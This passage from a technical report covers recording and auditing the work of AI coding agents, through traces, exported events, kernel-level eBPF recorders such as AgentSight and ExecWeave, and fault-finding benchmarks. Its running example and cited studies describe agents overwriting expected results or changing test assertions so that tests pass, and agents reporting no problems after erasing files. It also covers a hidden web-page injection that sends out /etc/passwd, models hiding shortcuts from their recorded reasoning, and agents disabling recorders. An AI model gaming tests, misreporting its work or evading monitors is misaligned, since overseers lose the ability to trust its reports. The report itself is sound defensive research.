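
Claude Code also keeps a transcript of each session on the user's machine, in the ".claude" folder in the home directory. Each block of content in a model reply, such as a passage of text or a tool request, has its own entry. Files beside the transcript hold material such as tool results.

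Events and transcript entries share identifiers, so an engineer who finds a suspicious tool call in the exported events can look it up in the transcript. Anthropic warns that the transcript's format is internal and changes between versions, so software that matches events to transcript entries may break after any update.

By default, Claude Code deletes transcripts after 30 days. The deletion runs in the background during a later session, so files on an unused laptop remain until the next session, which may delete them. An investigator should copy the transcript folder before starting Claude Code on that machine. Administrators can change the retention period and collect an event that records the number of deleted transcripts.

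In the example, if an accountant found the wrong sales total at the end of the year, both the transcript and the trace would probably be gone. The transcript files are also stored under the user's own account, so the user could edit them, and so could a command that the agent runs if Claude Code's permissions allow it. Exported events are safer from such edits because a copy has already left the machine.

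### Summaries and sub-agents

A model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, so when a conversation gets too long, Claude Code replaces it with a summary. This process is called compaction. An event records whether the user or Claude Code started the compaction, whether it succeeded, and the approximate number of tokens before and after.

Suppose the user had written "Don't change any expected results" hours before asking for the repair. Compaction then reduces the conversation from 180,000 tokens to 12,000, and the summary omits that sentence. The compaction event would record the two token counts but not that the instruction was lost. If the customer had turned on prompt logging, a reader could still find the instruction in events that Claude Code exported earlier. They might then conclude that the agent ignored it, when it was no longer in the agent's prompt.

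An engineer needs the summary itself to establish what was in the model's context. Claude Code generates it with a model call labelled "compact". With raw requests on, the engineer can read the call's input and the resulting summary, and can check the next request for the missing sentence. Transcripts are a less certain source because their format changes, so an organisation that intends to rely on them should test what its installed version retains from before a compaction.

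Claude Code can also pass part of a task to a sub-agent, which works in a conversation of its own and returns a result to the main one. Suppose the main agent had delegated the repair. Its own conversation might then contain only the request and "The test now passes," with no mention of "make fix". In a trace, the sub-agent's model requests and tool calls appear under the tool call that started it:

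```
claude_code.interaction
├─ claude_code.llm_request              requests a sub-agent
├─ claude_code.tool          Agent      "Repair the failing test"
│  ├─ claude_code.llm_request
│  ├─ claude_code.tool       Read       test_report.py
│  ├─ claude_code.llm_request
│  ├─ claude_code.tool       Bash       make fix
│  └─ ...
└─ claude_code.llm_request              final answer
```

Events have no such tree, so a reader has to group them by identifier. Since version 2.1.310, a sub-agent's events have included its own identifier and, if another sub-agent started it, that sub-agent's identifier. With older versions, an engineer with only events might not be able to tell apart two sub-agents of the same type working at the same time.

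When a sub-agent finishes, another event records its running time and number of tool calls. Anthropic explains that the event's "total_tokens" field covers only the sub-agent's last model request. For the example's four calls, the field would show 2,770 tokens, although the four requests and replies total 10,200.

### The export from the Claude Platform

On 14 October 2026, Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to the Claude Platform, its service for developers who build software on Claude. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, the beta covers the Messages API, through which programs send prompts to Claude, and Claude Managed Agents. With Managed Agents, Anthropic runs both the model and the harness, and executes the agent's code in a sandbox (Anthropic, *Claude Managed Agents*).

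The spans can come from either end of the connection. Anthropic's client libraries (SDKs) for seven programming languages can produce them inside the customer's program, and Anthropic's servers can send them directly to the customer's observability platform. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026), a guide for web agencies, compares the two:

| | SDK tracing | API tracing |
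|---|---|---|
| Where the spans start | The customer's program | Anthropic's servers |
| Who can turn it on | Anyone who can change the code | An administrator, in Anthropic's web console |
| Programs it covers | Those that use a Claude SDK | Any |
| Tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search | No | Yes |
| Tools in the customer's program | Yes, if the SDK's tool runner executes them | No |
| Where it works | Any cloud platform | Claude Platform and Claude Platform on AWS |

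Using SDK tracing and the provider's tracing together gives better coverage, since each records tools that the other misses. When both are on, the spans for a request join one trace. A company that reaches Claude through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Microsoft Foundry can use only SDK tracing, so its traces leave out the tools that run on the provider's side.

API tracing partly solves the earlier problem with provider-run tools, because a span from Anthropic's servers can show how long a web search took, which the customer's harness can't measure. But the span is still the provider's own record of its work, and the customer has no independent record to check it against.

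The spans contain each request's timing, token counts, tool calls and errors. They use OpenTelemetry's generative-AI names, which Claude Code's spans do not, so a company using both products gets two sets of names. According to Digital Matters, the names may change during the beta, and Anthropic advises developers to stay on a fixed SDK version.

API tracing has two content settings. The default, "Metadata only", leaves out prompts and responses. "Full content" sends them to the observability platform, so a second company may hold customers' conversations. Digital Matters recommends that agencies get a client's written agreement before turning this setting on. This matters more for API tracing than for SDK tracing, because an administrator can start API tracing for programs whose developers never added tracing code.

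*Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026) presents the export as a convenience for developers who already have monitoring tools. The export may become more than a convenience, because some of the information is moving to the provider. On 2 November, Anthropic launched a beta feature called message threads, in which the API keeps the conversation on its servers and the program sends only the new messages each time. According to Anthropic, a thread expires five minutes after its last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

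Message threads reduce traffic, but the last request in the example run would contain only "1 passed", so a gateway could no longer recover the whole run from it. The gateway would have to keep every request, and losing one would leave a gap in the record.

### The example from both ends

Suppose the agent in the example is Claude Code, with traces, prompts and all tool text turned on, and that the company also has API tracing with full content. The two records would contain:

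| What happened | Claude Code's trace | Anthropic's API trace |
|---|---|---|
| Four model calls | Four spans | Four spans |
| The agent read test_report.py | A tool span with the path and text | No tool span, but the text is in the next prompt |
| The user approved "make fix" | A span with the decision and its source | Nothing |
| The harness ran "make fix" | A tool span with the command, its duration and "Done." | No tool span, but the request and "Done." are in the messages |
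| Make started the script | Nothing | Nothing |
| The script overwrote expected_report.txt | Nothing | Nothing |

With the default settings, the provider's trace would contain only the model calls and the gaps between them, so the four seconds spent running "make fix" would look the same as four seconds in which the user was reading.

A reader can move between the two records. When Claude Code connects directly to Anthropic's API with tracing on, it sends its trace context with each model request and stores a link to the server's trace when the reply arrives. It doesn't send the context when it connects through another company's cloud service, and it sends it through a customer's gateway only if someone turns that setting on.

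The provider's record is most useful when the record from the user's machine is incomplete. In the earlier crash at second 19, the surviving spans showed a request for "make fix" but not whether it ran. By then the harness had sent its third request to the model, with "Done." in the prompt. If Anthropic's servers recorded that request with full content, their span would show that the command had finished, and it wouldn't depend on an exporter in the crashed process.

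The two records can also conflict. If a hook rewrote "make fix" before it ran, the provider's trace would still contain the command the model requested, and only the user's machine would have a record of the command that ran. If a connection fails before any reply arrives, Claude Code records a failed request that the provider may have completed.

A company can use the provider's figures to check whether its own export is complete. Since 29 October, Anthropic has offered a beta interface that reports token usage by model, API key and user. If it shows 50 million tokens for an API key and Claude Code's exported metrics add up to 40 million, either some sessions didn't export their data or another program used the same key.

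Neither Claude Code nor the Claude Platform records anything inside "make fix", although Claude Code provides part of what is needed to trace it. With tracing on, Claude Code gives every shell command an environment variable containing the trace context, so make and the script would both inherit the trace identifier. An instrumented script could then produce a span under the Bash call. The script would also need an address to send the span to, because Claude Code by design does not pass its own export settings to the commands it starts. The script in the example has neither instrumentation nor an address.

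If the run moved to Managed Agents, Anthropic would keep the record instead of the user, but this gap would remain. Anthropic's harness would run "make fix" in its own sandbox and could record the command and its output, but the script would still print nothing about the file.

Version control offers one way around the problem. If the agent in the example had committed its work with git, Claude Code's event for that command could have included the commit's identifier. A reader could then have looked up the commit and seen that expected_report.txt had changed.

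OpenAI's Codex, which also runs on the user's machine, exports log events and metrics for model requests, tool calls and sessions. OpenTelemetry's overview of coding assistants lists traces for VS Code Copilot and Claude Code but not for Codex. In the example, an engineer would therefore get separate entries for four model requests and three tool calls, without a tree showing which tool call belonged to which request. Ordering the entries by time is easy when an agent takes one step at a time, but harder when it runs several tools in parallel.

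### Recorded reasoning

Current models often write out intermediate reasoning, which Anthropic calls thinking, before they answer or request a tool. Developers can't turn thinking off on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Thinking looks like the most valuable part of a run for an investigator, because it might explain why the agent chose "make fix".

Claude Code's standard export doesn't include the model's thinking. The events for model replies omit it, and the raw requests and replies have it removed, whatever the customer's settings. Anthropic's list of attributes for a model request also has no separate count of reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry's conventions have included one since version 1.41, so traces from other tools may show how much a model reasoned without showing the reasoning itself.

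Developers who call the API themselves can request the thinking of Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic released on 7 October, in "summarized" form. Otherwise, the API omits the text of the thinking. A trace built from these replies therefore contains at most a summary, which may leave out steps and may not use the model's own wording.

Thinking blocks matter even when a reader can't see their text, because the harness sends them back to the model in later requests. If a conversation moves from Claude Fable 5.2 to another model, the API drops Fable's thinking blocks and completes the request without an error. The customer's copy of that request contains blocks that the model never received.

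Thinking blocks also limit replay. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 rejects a request if the program has edited an earlier message but still sends back thinking from a later turn. An engineer who wants to change one message and continue from a later point has to remove that thinking first, so the new run's prompt differs from the original in both the edited message and the missing thinking.

A record of the model's full reasoning would not settle the matter either. If training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning, the model may learn to take them without mentioning them. Models can also solve some problems without writing down any steps.

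A reasoning field is therefore good evidence that the model produced certain text, or text that could be summarised that way, before it acted, but weaker evidence of why it acted. If the field before "make fix" contained "this will regenerate the expected file", a reader would have strong grounds to think that the model anticipated the overwriting and left it out of its final answer. If the field contained only "run the project's fix command", the model might still have expected the overwriting.

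The tool spans better show what the agent could have learned during the run. It opened test_report.py but never the project's list of make commands, so it had read no explanation of what "make fix" would do. It may have guessed, since many projects have a similar command.

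## AgentSight and ExecWeave: checking traces against the operating system

A tool span contains only what the harness reported. In the example run, the harness reported that "make fix" returned "Done." and exit code 0. The operating system started every process, opened every file and set up every network connection, so a recorder at that level can collect evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's own software.

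Public reports of agents damaging files suggest that the difference matters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues analysed 290 reports about Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and ten other harnesses in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026). In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred. Some agents changed a test's assertions to make it pass instead of fixing the code, much as in the example.

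In 77 of the reports, shell commands escaped restrictions that the harness applied to its own tools. The harness runs its file-reading and file-editing tools itself, so it can check and log each path, but a shell command starts a separate program. Of the users whose reaction is known, 83% noticed the harm immediately. This figure is probably too high for agents in general, because people rarely report harm they haven't noticed.

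### eBPF

To open a file, start another program or connect to a server, an ordinary program must make a system call to the kernel, the core of the operating system. A recorder that watches system calls therefore works for programs written in any language, whether or not anyone has instrumented them.

eBPF is a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small programs inside the kernel. Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, explain the mechanism. The administrator attaches an eBPF program to a hook, such as the point where a process starts. Before loading the program, the kernel's verifier analyses it and rejects it unless it can establish, for example, that its loops are bounded and its memory accesses are valid. The program then runs every time the event occurs. It can keep values between events in tables called maps and send records to an ordinary program outside the kernel.

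An administrator can also attach eBPF programs to functions in ordinary applications and libraries, using hooks called uprobes. In both cases, the eBPF program has to stay simple. The recorder in *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has only 512 bytes of stack (temporary working memory) in the kernel, so it does only basic classification there and reassembles messages outside the kernel.

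### How AgentSight combines two records

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses eBPF to record both the messages between an agent and its model and the agent's effects on the machine. Agents encrypt these messages with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, so a recorder on the network would collect only unreadable data. AgentSight instead attaches uprobes to `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, the TLS library functions that a program calls to send and receive data. `SSL_write` receives readable text before encryption, and `SSL_read` returns readable text after decryption, so AgentSight can copy the prompts and replies without a proxy.

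A second eBPF program records events such as process starts, file opens and network connections. Because a busy machine produces a huge number of these, AgentSight filters them in the kernel and keeps only events from the agent's process and its descendants. A program outside the kernel then links them to the model's replies using three signals:

| Signal | What it links | In the example |
|---|---|---|
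| Process lineage | Actions of processes that the agent started, directly or indirectly | Links make, the script and the file change to the agent |
| Temporal proximity | Actions within a window of 100–500 milliseconds after a reply | Links the reply at second 14 to the start of make, but not to a file change at second 17 |
| Argument matching | System calls whose arguments contain text from the reply | Links "make fix" to its process, but not to expected_report.txt, which the reply didn't mention |

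In the example, lineage is the most useful evidence. AgentSight can match "make fix" to the make process and then follow its descendants to the script that changed the file. Timing would have helped less if Claude Code had asked for permission and the user had taken three seconds to approve, because make would have started outside the window.

Zheng and colleagues write that the three signals together "definitively establish causal relationships". That claim is too strong, because two events can be close in time or mention the same file by coincidence. AgentSight also sends the linked events to a second language model told to act as a security analyst. The model's assessment may help a reader find a problem, but it is an interpretation, so the reader still has to check the underlying events.

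### AgentSight's tests

In the first of Zheng and colleagues' three case studies, a coding agent had to download and build a C project. The project's README sent the agent to a web page whose hidden instructions led it to read /etc/passwd, which lists the machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the agent's actions didn't fit its task. System-level recording is useful here because the agent disguised the harmful command as a step in the build.

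In the second case, a research agent kept calling a web search tool with the same incorrect arguments. AgentSight found the loop, but an ordinary trace would also have contained the repeated calls and their errors. In the third case, six Claude Code sub-agents worked on one repository and sometimes blocked each other by locking files. After merging events, AgentSight still had 3,153, far more than anyone would want to read one by one.

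These are single demonstrations. Zheng and colleagues don't report how often AgentSight links an event to the wrong reply or how often the second model flags a harmless run.

There is better evidence on AgentSight's effect on speed, because Bao and colleagues repeated the measurement with a newer version of Claude Code and similar tasks. The table shows running times without and with AgentSight:

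| Task | Zheng and colleagues, three runs | Bao and colleagues, five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s → 132.33 s (+3.4%) | 167.14 s → 174.70 s (+4.5%) |
| Writing code | 22.54 s → 23.64 s (+4.9%) | 100.40 s → 102.90 s (+2.5%) |
| Compiling a project | 92.40 s → 92.72 s (+0.4%) | 23.00 s → 23.40 s (+1.7%) |

Both sets average 2.9%, the basis for AgentSight's advertised overhead of "less than 3%", although some tasks exceeded 3%. The figures for individual tasks are less certain, because an agent's running time varies even without tracing, depending on the speed of the model and the number of calls the agent makes. In one comparison by Bao and colleagues, a partly disabled recorder appeared to make compilation 0.1% faster.

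AgentSight also works differently with different agents. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, the documentation of a recent release, Claude Code has its TLS library built into its own program file, so AgentSight has to find the TLS functions there. It can't read Cursor's model traffic through eBPF. For Cursor, and on Windows and macOS, it reads the session files that agents write about themselves. A record based on these files is not independent of the agent's software, so an investigator should check which source AgentSight used for a given session.

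### Effects that continue after the agent stops

AgentSight's filter follows the agent's descendant processes, so it can miss an effect that passes through a file to an unrelated process. Bao and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it with cron, a system service that runs commands at set times. An hour later, cron runs the script, which connects to an attacker's machine. The agent didn't start cron, so the filter excludes the event, and an hour is far longer than AgentSight's time window.

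AgentLoupe addresses this by attaching a label to the model interaction and passing it on through the kernel. A process passes its label to the processes it starts and the files it writes, and any process that later opens a labelled file receives that file's label. When cron opens the script, the label links the resulting connection to the agent's earlier conversation. Bao and colleagues traced this attack and another in which an agent left harmful instructions in a file for a later session to read. AgentLoupe slowed the three tasks by 4.5% to 8.0%.

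Cui and colleagues' Agent-Warden follows processes and files in a similar way without reading the model's traffic. It records a link only after a read or write has succeeded, so a denied attempt doesn't look like a completed one. In a controlled test, it reconstructed a chain through a file that was missing from the application's trace. It slowed the tested workloads by 0.2% to 3.5%.

In the example, labels would also connect "make fix" to the passing test. The script would pass its label to expected_report.txt, and the test would receive that label when it opened the file. A reader could then see that the test had used a file that "make fix" had just changed.

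But labels show only possible influence, and they can spread widely. If a backup program opens expected_report.txt, it receives the label too, and every file it writes afterwards may appear to depend on the agent. To avoid losing track of short-lived processes, Cui and colleagues also have Agent-Warden link each process back to its parent when the process ends, even if no data passed between them. Bao and colleagues limit the spread by starting a new label for each independent prompt, but they haven't measured how often AgentLoupe adds a false link or misses a real one.

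### ExecWeave's graph

ExecWeave, which Wong and Chen described in October 2026, puts more emphasis on avoiding false links. They argue that a wrong link can be more damaging than a missing one, because it may blame one agent for something another agent did. ExecWeave therefore keeps evidence from different sources separate:

| Channel | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| Agent software | Prompts, tool calls, results and delegation, as reported by the harness or framework |
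| Gateway | Requests and replies that pass through a proxy |
| Model runtime | Records from the software that runs the model, such as a local model server |
| Operating system | Processes, file activity and network connections |

Many runs will have only some of these channels. ExecWeave leaves the original records unchanged and builds a graph from them. Each node has a type, such as agent, tool call, command, process or file. Each link also has a type and is labeled with where its evidence came from, whether ExecWeave inferred the link, and whether the evidence supports a causal connection.

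The graph combines repeated observations of the same link but counts occurrences and pieces of evidence separately. If a process opens a file 17 times, the link has 17 occurrences. If a harness sends the same identified event 17 times, ExecWeave can count one occurrence with 17 pieces of evidence, so a replayed log doesn't look like 17 separate actions.

Users can choose between two collectors for the operating-system channel. The portable collector runs on Linux, macOS and Windows, and checks at regular intervals which processes and connections exist. It also receives notices of file changes, but these don't identify the process responsible. The Linux-only collector uses strace, which logs the system calls of a program and its descendants, and can identify which process opened a file.

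Wong and Chen grade each link by the strength of its evidence:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | A system-call record ties the action to a process, and the link is marked as causal |
| B | Periodic checks of running processes support the link, and it is marked as causal |
| C | The event occurred during the session, or its evidence is explicitly marked as non-causal |
| D | ExecWeave inferred the link |
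| U | There is too little information to assign another grade |

A conclusion that depends on several links gets the grade of its weakest link. The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not how harmful the event was, so a harmless file read could get an A while an erased disk gets a D. They are also reliable only if each collector's reports are accurate, because ExecWeave doesn't verify where an event came from.

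### Matching a command to a process

The hardest link to establish is between the agent's records and the operating system's. A harness may report the command "make fix", while the operating system records a process called make with a process number. Usually nothing in the two records identifies them as the same event. ExecWeave has an optional matching procedure for this:

1. It reads the command from the tool call. It skips commands that don't identify a separate program, such as those built into the shell.
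2. It searches a time window that starts when the command appears in the agent's records. By default the window lasts up to three seconds, but it ends sooner if the tool call finishes or a later command appears.
3. It lists the processes in that window that fit the command, based on the program's name, the beginning of the command line or the arguments.
4. If exactly one process fits, ExecWeave links it to the tool call and marks the link as inferred and non-causal. If no process fits, or more than one does, it makes no link.

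Let *K*(*s*) be the set of observed processes that fit command *s*. ExecWeave links *s* to a process only if *K*(*s*) has exactly one member. It gives each link a score between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the type of match, but the score isn't a probability and isn't used to choose between several matching processes.

This rule can leave out correct links. In large projects, make often starts further copies of itself. If that happened in the example, two processes might fit "make fix" and ExecWeave would abstain, even though both belong to the same command. ExecWeave could also miss the process if the harness logged the command before asking for permission and the user took more than three seconds to approve it.

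The rule can also produce a wrong link when the collector misses a process. Suppose an agent runs "make fix" at the same moment in two copies of a project. If the collector records both processes, each tool call has two candidates and ExecWeave makes no links. If one process ends before the collector's next check, each call has only one candidate. ExecWeave could then link both calls to that process, and one link would be wrong. Wong and Chen call this false uniqueness.

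### Testing ExecWeave

Wong and Chen tested the matching rule on artificial records for which they knew the right answer. When several processes fitted a command, ExecWeave abstained, while a version that always chose the nearest process made false links. But when they removed the true process and left one similar process in the record, ExecWeave could wrongly link the command to that process. A simpler rule that matched only the program's path performed just as well on these tests. The tests don't show how accurate ExecWeave's links are in real agent runs.

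How often the collector misses a process depends on how long the process runs and how often the collector checks. If a process lasts *L* milliseconds and the checks are *T* milliseconds apart, the chance that at least one check finds it should be about *L*/*T*, up to 100%. Wong and Chen started short-lived processes at random moments and counted how many the portable collector found. The last column applies the *L*/*T* estimate to their results:

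| Median duration of the process | Time between checks | Processes found | Expected from *L*/*T* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 of 30 (60%) | 82% |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 of 30 (0%) | 3% |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 of 30 (57%) | 72% |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 of 30 (70%) | 61% |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 of 30 (43%) | 53% |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 of 30 (100%) | 100% |

The estimate matches the general pattern, but the collector did worse than expected with the shortest interval. The 95% confidence interval for 18 out of 30 is about 42% to 75%, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the shortfall. Wong and Chen point to delays in starting processes and running the checks.

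Many commands agents run, such as copying or deleting a small file, finish within a few milliseconds. Checking every half-second, the portable collector would miss most of them, so a process missing from its record is only weak evidence that the process didn't run.

The collector also slowed the test programs considerably. Each program repeatedly wrote, read and calculated a hash of a file, and started some child processes:

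| Workload | File rounds | Median time without collector | Median time with collector | Median overhead in paired runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 64 | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% |
| Medium | 4,000 | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% |
| Long | 20,000 | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% |

The 408.8% overhead is less than 0.4 seconds, and much of that is probably the fixed time needed to start and stop the collector. But the longest test took about 2.6 seconds longer. These percentages aren't directly comparable with AgentSight's, because Zheng and colleagues timed agents that spent much of their time waiting for a model. In the example run, tools take up 15 of the 40 seconds. If the collector slowed them by 62.3%, the whole run would take about nine seconds longer, an increase of 23%.

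Wong and Chen also tested ExecWeave on one real run, which used the agent framework AutoGen and a small model on the same machine. ExecWeave recorded all four model requests and replies and connected three agents to the same operating-system process, the framework itself. If that process had deleted a file, its process number wouldn't have shown which agent was responsible.

The ExecWeave paper doesn't measure performance on Windows or macOS, compare the tool directly with other products, or test a wide range of frameworks. It also doesn't test whether people find faults faster or more accurately with the graph. A detailed graph could help an investigator, but it could also lead them to trust a link that ExecWeave only inferred.

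### The changed file in the example

With ExecWeave's strace collector, the records from the four seconds of "make fix" might look like this:

```
source             second  record
harness            14.0    tool call: run "make fix"
operating system   14.1    make starts
operating system   17.2    make starts the script
operating system   17.3    script opens expected_report.txt for writing
harness            18.0    result: "Done.", exit code 0
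```

The change to expected_report.txt now leaves a record, which none of the earlier traces had. Connecting it to the agent's command requires three links:

| Link | Evidence | Likely grade |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call to make | Only one observed process fits the command | D |
| Make to script | System-call record of the process starting | A |
| Script to expected_report.txt | System-call record of the file opening | A |

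The conclusion that the agent's command changed the file gets a D, the grade of its weakest link. It is correct in the example, and a careful reader would probably accept it because only one command was running at the time. The portable collector would provide weaker evidence, recording with grade C that the file changed during the session but not naming the script. The graph would have no path from the tool call to the file, so the reader would have to rely on the timing.

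Wong and Chen suggest passing an identifier from the harness to the process, which would be more reliable than matching names and times. Claude Code already passes trace context to each shell command in an environment variable. A recorder could read this variable from the make process and link the process to the right tool call, even if several copies of make were running.

None of this shows what the script wrote. ExecWeave's strace collector records that a process opened a file for writing, but not the data it wrote. To judge whether the change was legitimate, a reader needs the old and new versions of expected_report.txt. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) describes a similar problem in published agent traces. In one run, a source file that had contained text was empty after the agent copied a temporary file over it. The copy is the obvious explanation, but the traces lacked hashes of the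 file before and after each command, which would have tied the change to a particular step.

System-call records also contain much that a reader doesn't need, because even simple commands load libraries and check many files. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes a system that runs an agent's command in advance, compares the files before and after, and reports the effects. For one command, it reduced a 165 KB system trace to a 3.4 KB report. A similar report on "make fix" could show the old and new sales totals side by side, which is more useful here than the full list of system calls.

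The filesystem can also hold changes back until someone approves them. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a filesystem that shows the agent which files each command changed and lets it undo the changes. In 8 of 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, the agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the agents thought the changes seemed to serve their goal. The new expected_report.txt could easily be mistaken for such a change, because it makes the test pass. YoloFS would still leave it for the user to accept or reject.

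### OpenTelemetry's own eBPF tool

OpenTelemetry eBPF Instrumentation (OBI) reached version 1.0.0 on 30 October 2026, according to OpenTelemetry (2026). It produces spans for Linux programs without changes to their code. For agents, it can record calls to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other providers, as well as messages sent through the Model Context Protocol.

This is useful when a developer can't modify an agent or wants to monitor many programs at once. However, most of the model-call features need extra configuration. OpenTelemetry doesn't trace generative AI by default, and users also have to allocate memory for copying message contents. They must switch on the reader for each provider separately, according to OpenTelemetry's *OBI Config v2 reference*.

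By default, OBI also excludes services that already export OpenTelemetry data. This avoids duplicate spans, but a company that wants to check an agent's own trace with OBI would have to change the setting. According to the documentation for version 0.10.0, OBI could copy at most 262,144 bytes of one request. In the earlier example of a run with 200 model calls, only about the first 65 requests would each fit within that limit.

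In the example run, OBI could record the four model calls, much as a gateway would, but not the overwritten file. It tracks network requests, databases and similar services, and its feature list doesn't include changes to local files. OpenTelemetry also says that developers still need instrumentation inside the program for details that eBPF can't derive.

AgentSight and OBI can both export the model calls they capture as OpenTelemetry spans. AgentSight also records processes and files, while OBI is the more natural choice for a company that already uses OpenTelemetry and mainly wants to monitor services.

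### When the extra record is worth it

In the example, checking the project's version history would reveal the changed file with less effort than using any of these systems. But version control covers only the project. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 42% of the reports with a known scope involved harm elsewhere, such as damage to system files, personal files or passwords. Version control also doesn't record files that a command only reads. If a build script copied a password and sent it to another server, the project might look unchanged, but a system-level recorder could log both the file access and the connection.

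A tool that reads traffic before encryption poses a considerable privacy risk because it can collect every prompt and reply, along with any passwords or personal data in them. eunomia-bpf warns users to treat AgentSight's stored records as sensitive. AgentSight's probes also need administrator rights, so users have to trust the recorder. A company could reduce the risk by running agents in a separate virtual machine and recording only that machine, or by storing file names and process details without message contents.

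Administrator rights also affect how reliable the evidence is, because an agent that has them might be able to stop the recorder or delete its files. Zheng and colleagues describe the boundary between programs and the kernel as tamper-proof. Cui and colleagues more carefully assume only that the agent has not gained control of the kernel. Protecting stored records is a separate problem.

A local recorder also can't observe work on another machine. If the example agent ran "make fix" through a remote tool server, AgentSight could record the request and the "Done." that came back, but not the change to expected_report.txt, which would happen on the server. If the company running the agent also runs the server, it can install a second recorder there to capture the change. Otherwise, it has to rely on the server operator's records, as it does for tools that a model provider runs. For a refund,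 for example, the payment company's transaction records may be the best available evidence that the money moved.

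## TRAIL, Who&When and the Holistic Agent Leaderboard: finding faults in traces

Even a complete trace is only useful if a reader can find the fault in it. Researchers test this by asking a language model what went wrong in traces where experts have already marked the mistakes, then comparing its answers with the experts' marks. A few studies have also tested people.

### TRAIL

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) contains 148 traces in OpenInference's format. Most come from a research agent answering questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and several steps of reasoning. About 30 come from a coding agent working on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports. The researchers gave the coding agent extra restrictions, such as limits on output length, to provoke more errors, so the traces don't show how often agents make mistakes in ordinary use.

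Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging read the model and tool spans in order. For each error they recorded the span's identifier, a category, the evidence, a description and the impact. They found 841 errors, almost six per trace, in three groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Reasoning | Inventing facts or tool results, misreading a tool's output, choosing the wrong tool, formatting output badly, not following instructions |
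| Planning and coordination | Forgetting earlier context, repeating tool calls needlessly, drifting from the goal |
| System execution | Faulty tool definitions, missing permissions, rate limits, timeouts |

Bad formatting and failures to follow instructions make up 42% of the errors in TRAIL. Many of the agents' output errors had little effect on the result, but a model can still earn points for finding them.

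The first reading took about 30 minutes for a GAIA trace and 40 for a coding trace. Four rounds of verification added 20 minutes each, for a total of 110 to 120 minutes per trace. This doesn't include checking facts outside the trace, such as whether a web page supported the agent's claim.

Deshpande and colleagues report high agreement because reviewers of 63 traces changed the labels on only 5.3% of GAIA spans and 5.6% of coding spans. But most spans contain no errors, and those are usually easy to agree on. Reviewers changed the labels on about 25 of the 444 coding spans. At the dataset's average error rate, only about 84 of the 444 would contain errors, so reviewers may have changed the labels on up to 30% of the spans with errors.

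A model taking the test receives the whole trace and must list every error with its span and category. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) defines location accuracy as the share of the model's reported error spans that the experts also marked. Joint accuracy also requires the right category. A model that correctly reports one obvious error and misses five others therefore scores 100% on both measures. A third measure, the F1 score for categories, penalises both missed errors and false alarms.

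In 2025, the best model was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a joint accuracy of 18% on the GAIA traces and 5% on the coding traces. Its accuracy at finding the right span was higher, at 55% and 24%. Three of the eight models couldn't process the coding traces because the traces were too long. Almost every model missed cases where an agent had lost track of earlier context, which a reader can find only by comparing distant parts of a trace.

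### Who&When

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower problem of identifying which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step, when a team of agents fails. Their dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 systems. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and the logs from those have at most 10 steps. The other logs, which have up to 130 steps, come from Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which a coordinator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code.

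In Who&When, annotators named an agent and a step and explained the mistake in their own words, rather than choosing from fixed error categories. An agent's mistake at a given step is decisive if the run failed but would have succeeded with that mistake corrected and the later steps adjusted to match. If a run has several decisive mistakes, the earliest counts.

The three expert annotators judged this from the logs and the websites the agents had used. They spent 84 hours on the work, or about 27 minutes per failure. Each was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. They settled these by discussion and then checked one another's work. The final labels are therefore a consensus and don't show how often three people working alone would choose the same step.

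Zhang and colleagues scored models on the percentage of agents and steps they named correctly. They tested three ways of using GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. These are averages across both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

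| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

The paper's headline accuracy figures, 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, come from different methods. The method that was best at naming the agent did worse than chance at naming the step.

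### Why the step is harder to name than the agent

Naming the step is harder than naming the agent partly because there are more steps to choose from. Magentic-One has five agents, but a log can have 130 steps. Its web-browsing agent also makes more decisive mistakes than any other, so it is a good guess even without knowing anything about a particular run. For logs of 93 steps or more, all three methods named the correct step close to 0% of the time.

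Mistakes also cause later mistakes. If an agent opens the wrong web page, its notes, calculations and final answer may all be wrong. A model that identifies one of these later errors as the cause gets the step wrong, but it still gets the agent right if the same agent made both errors.

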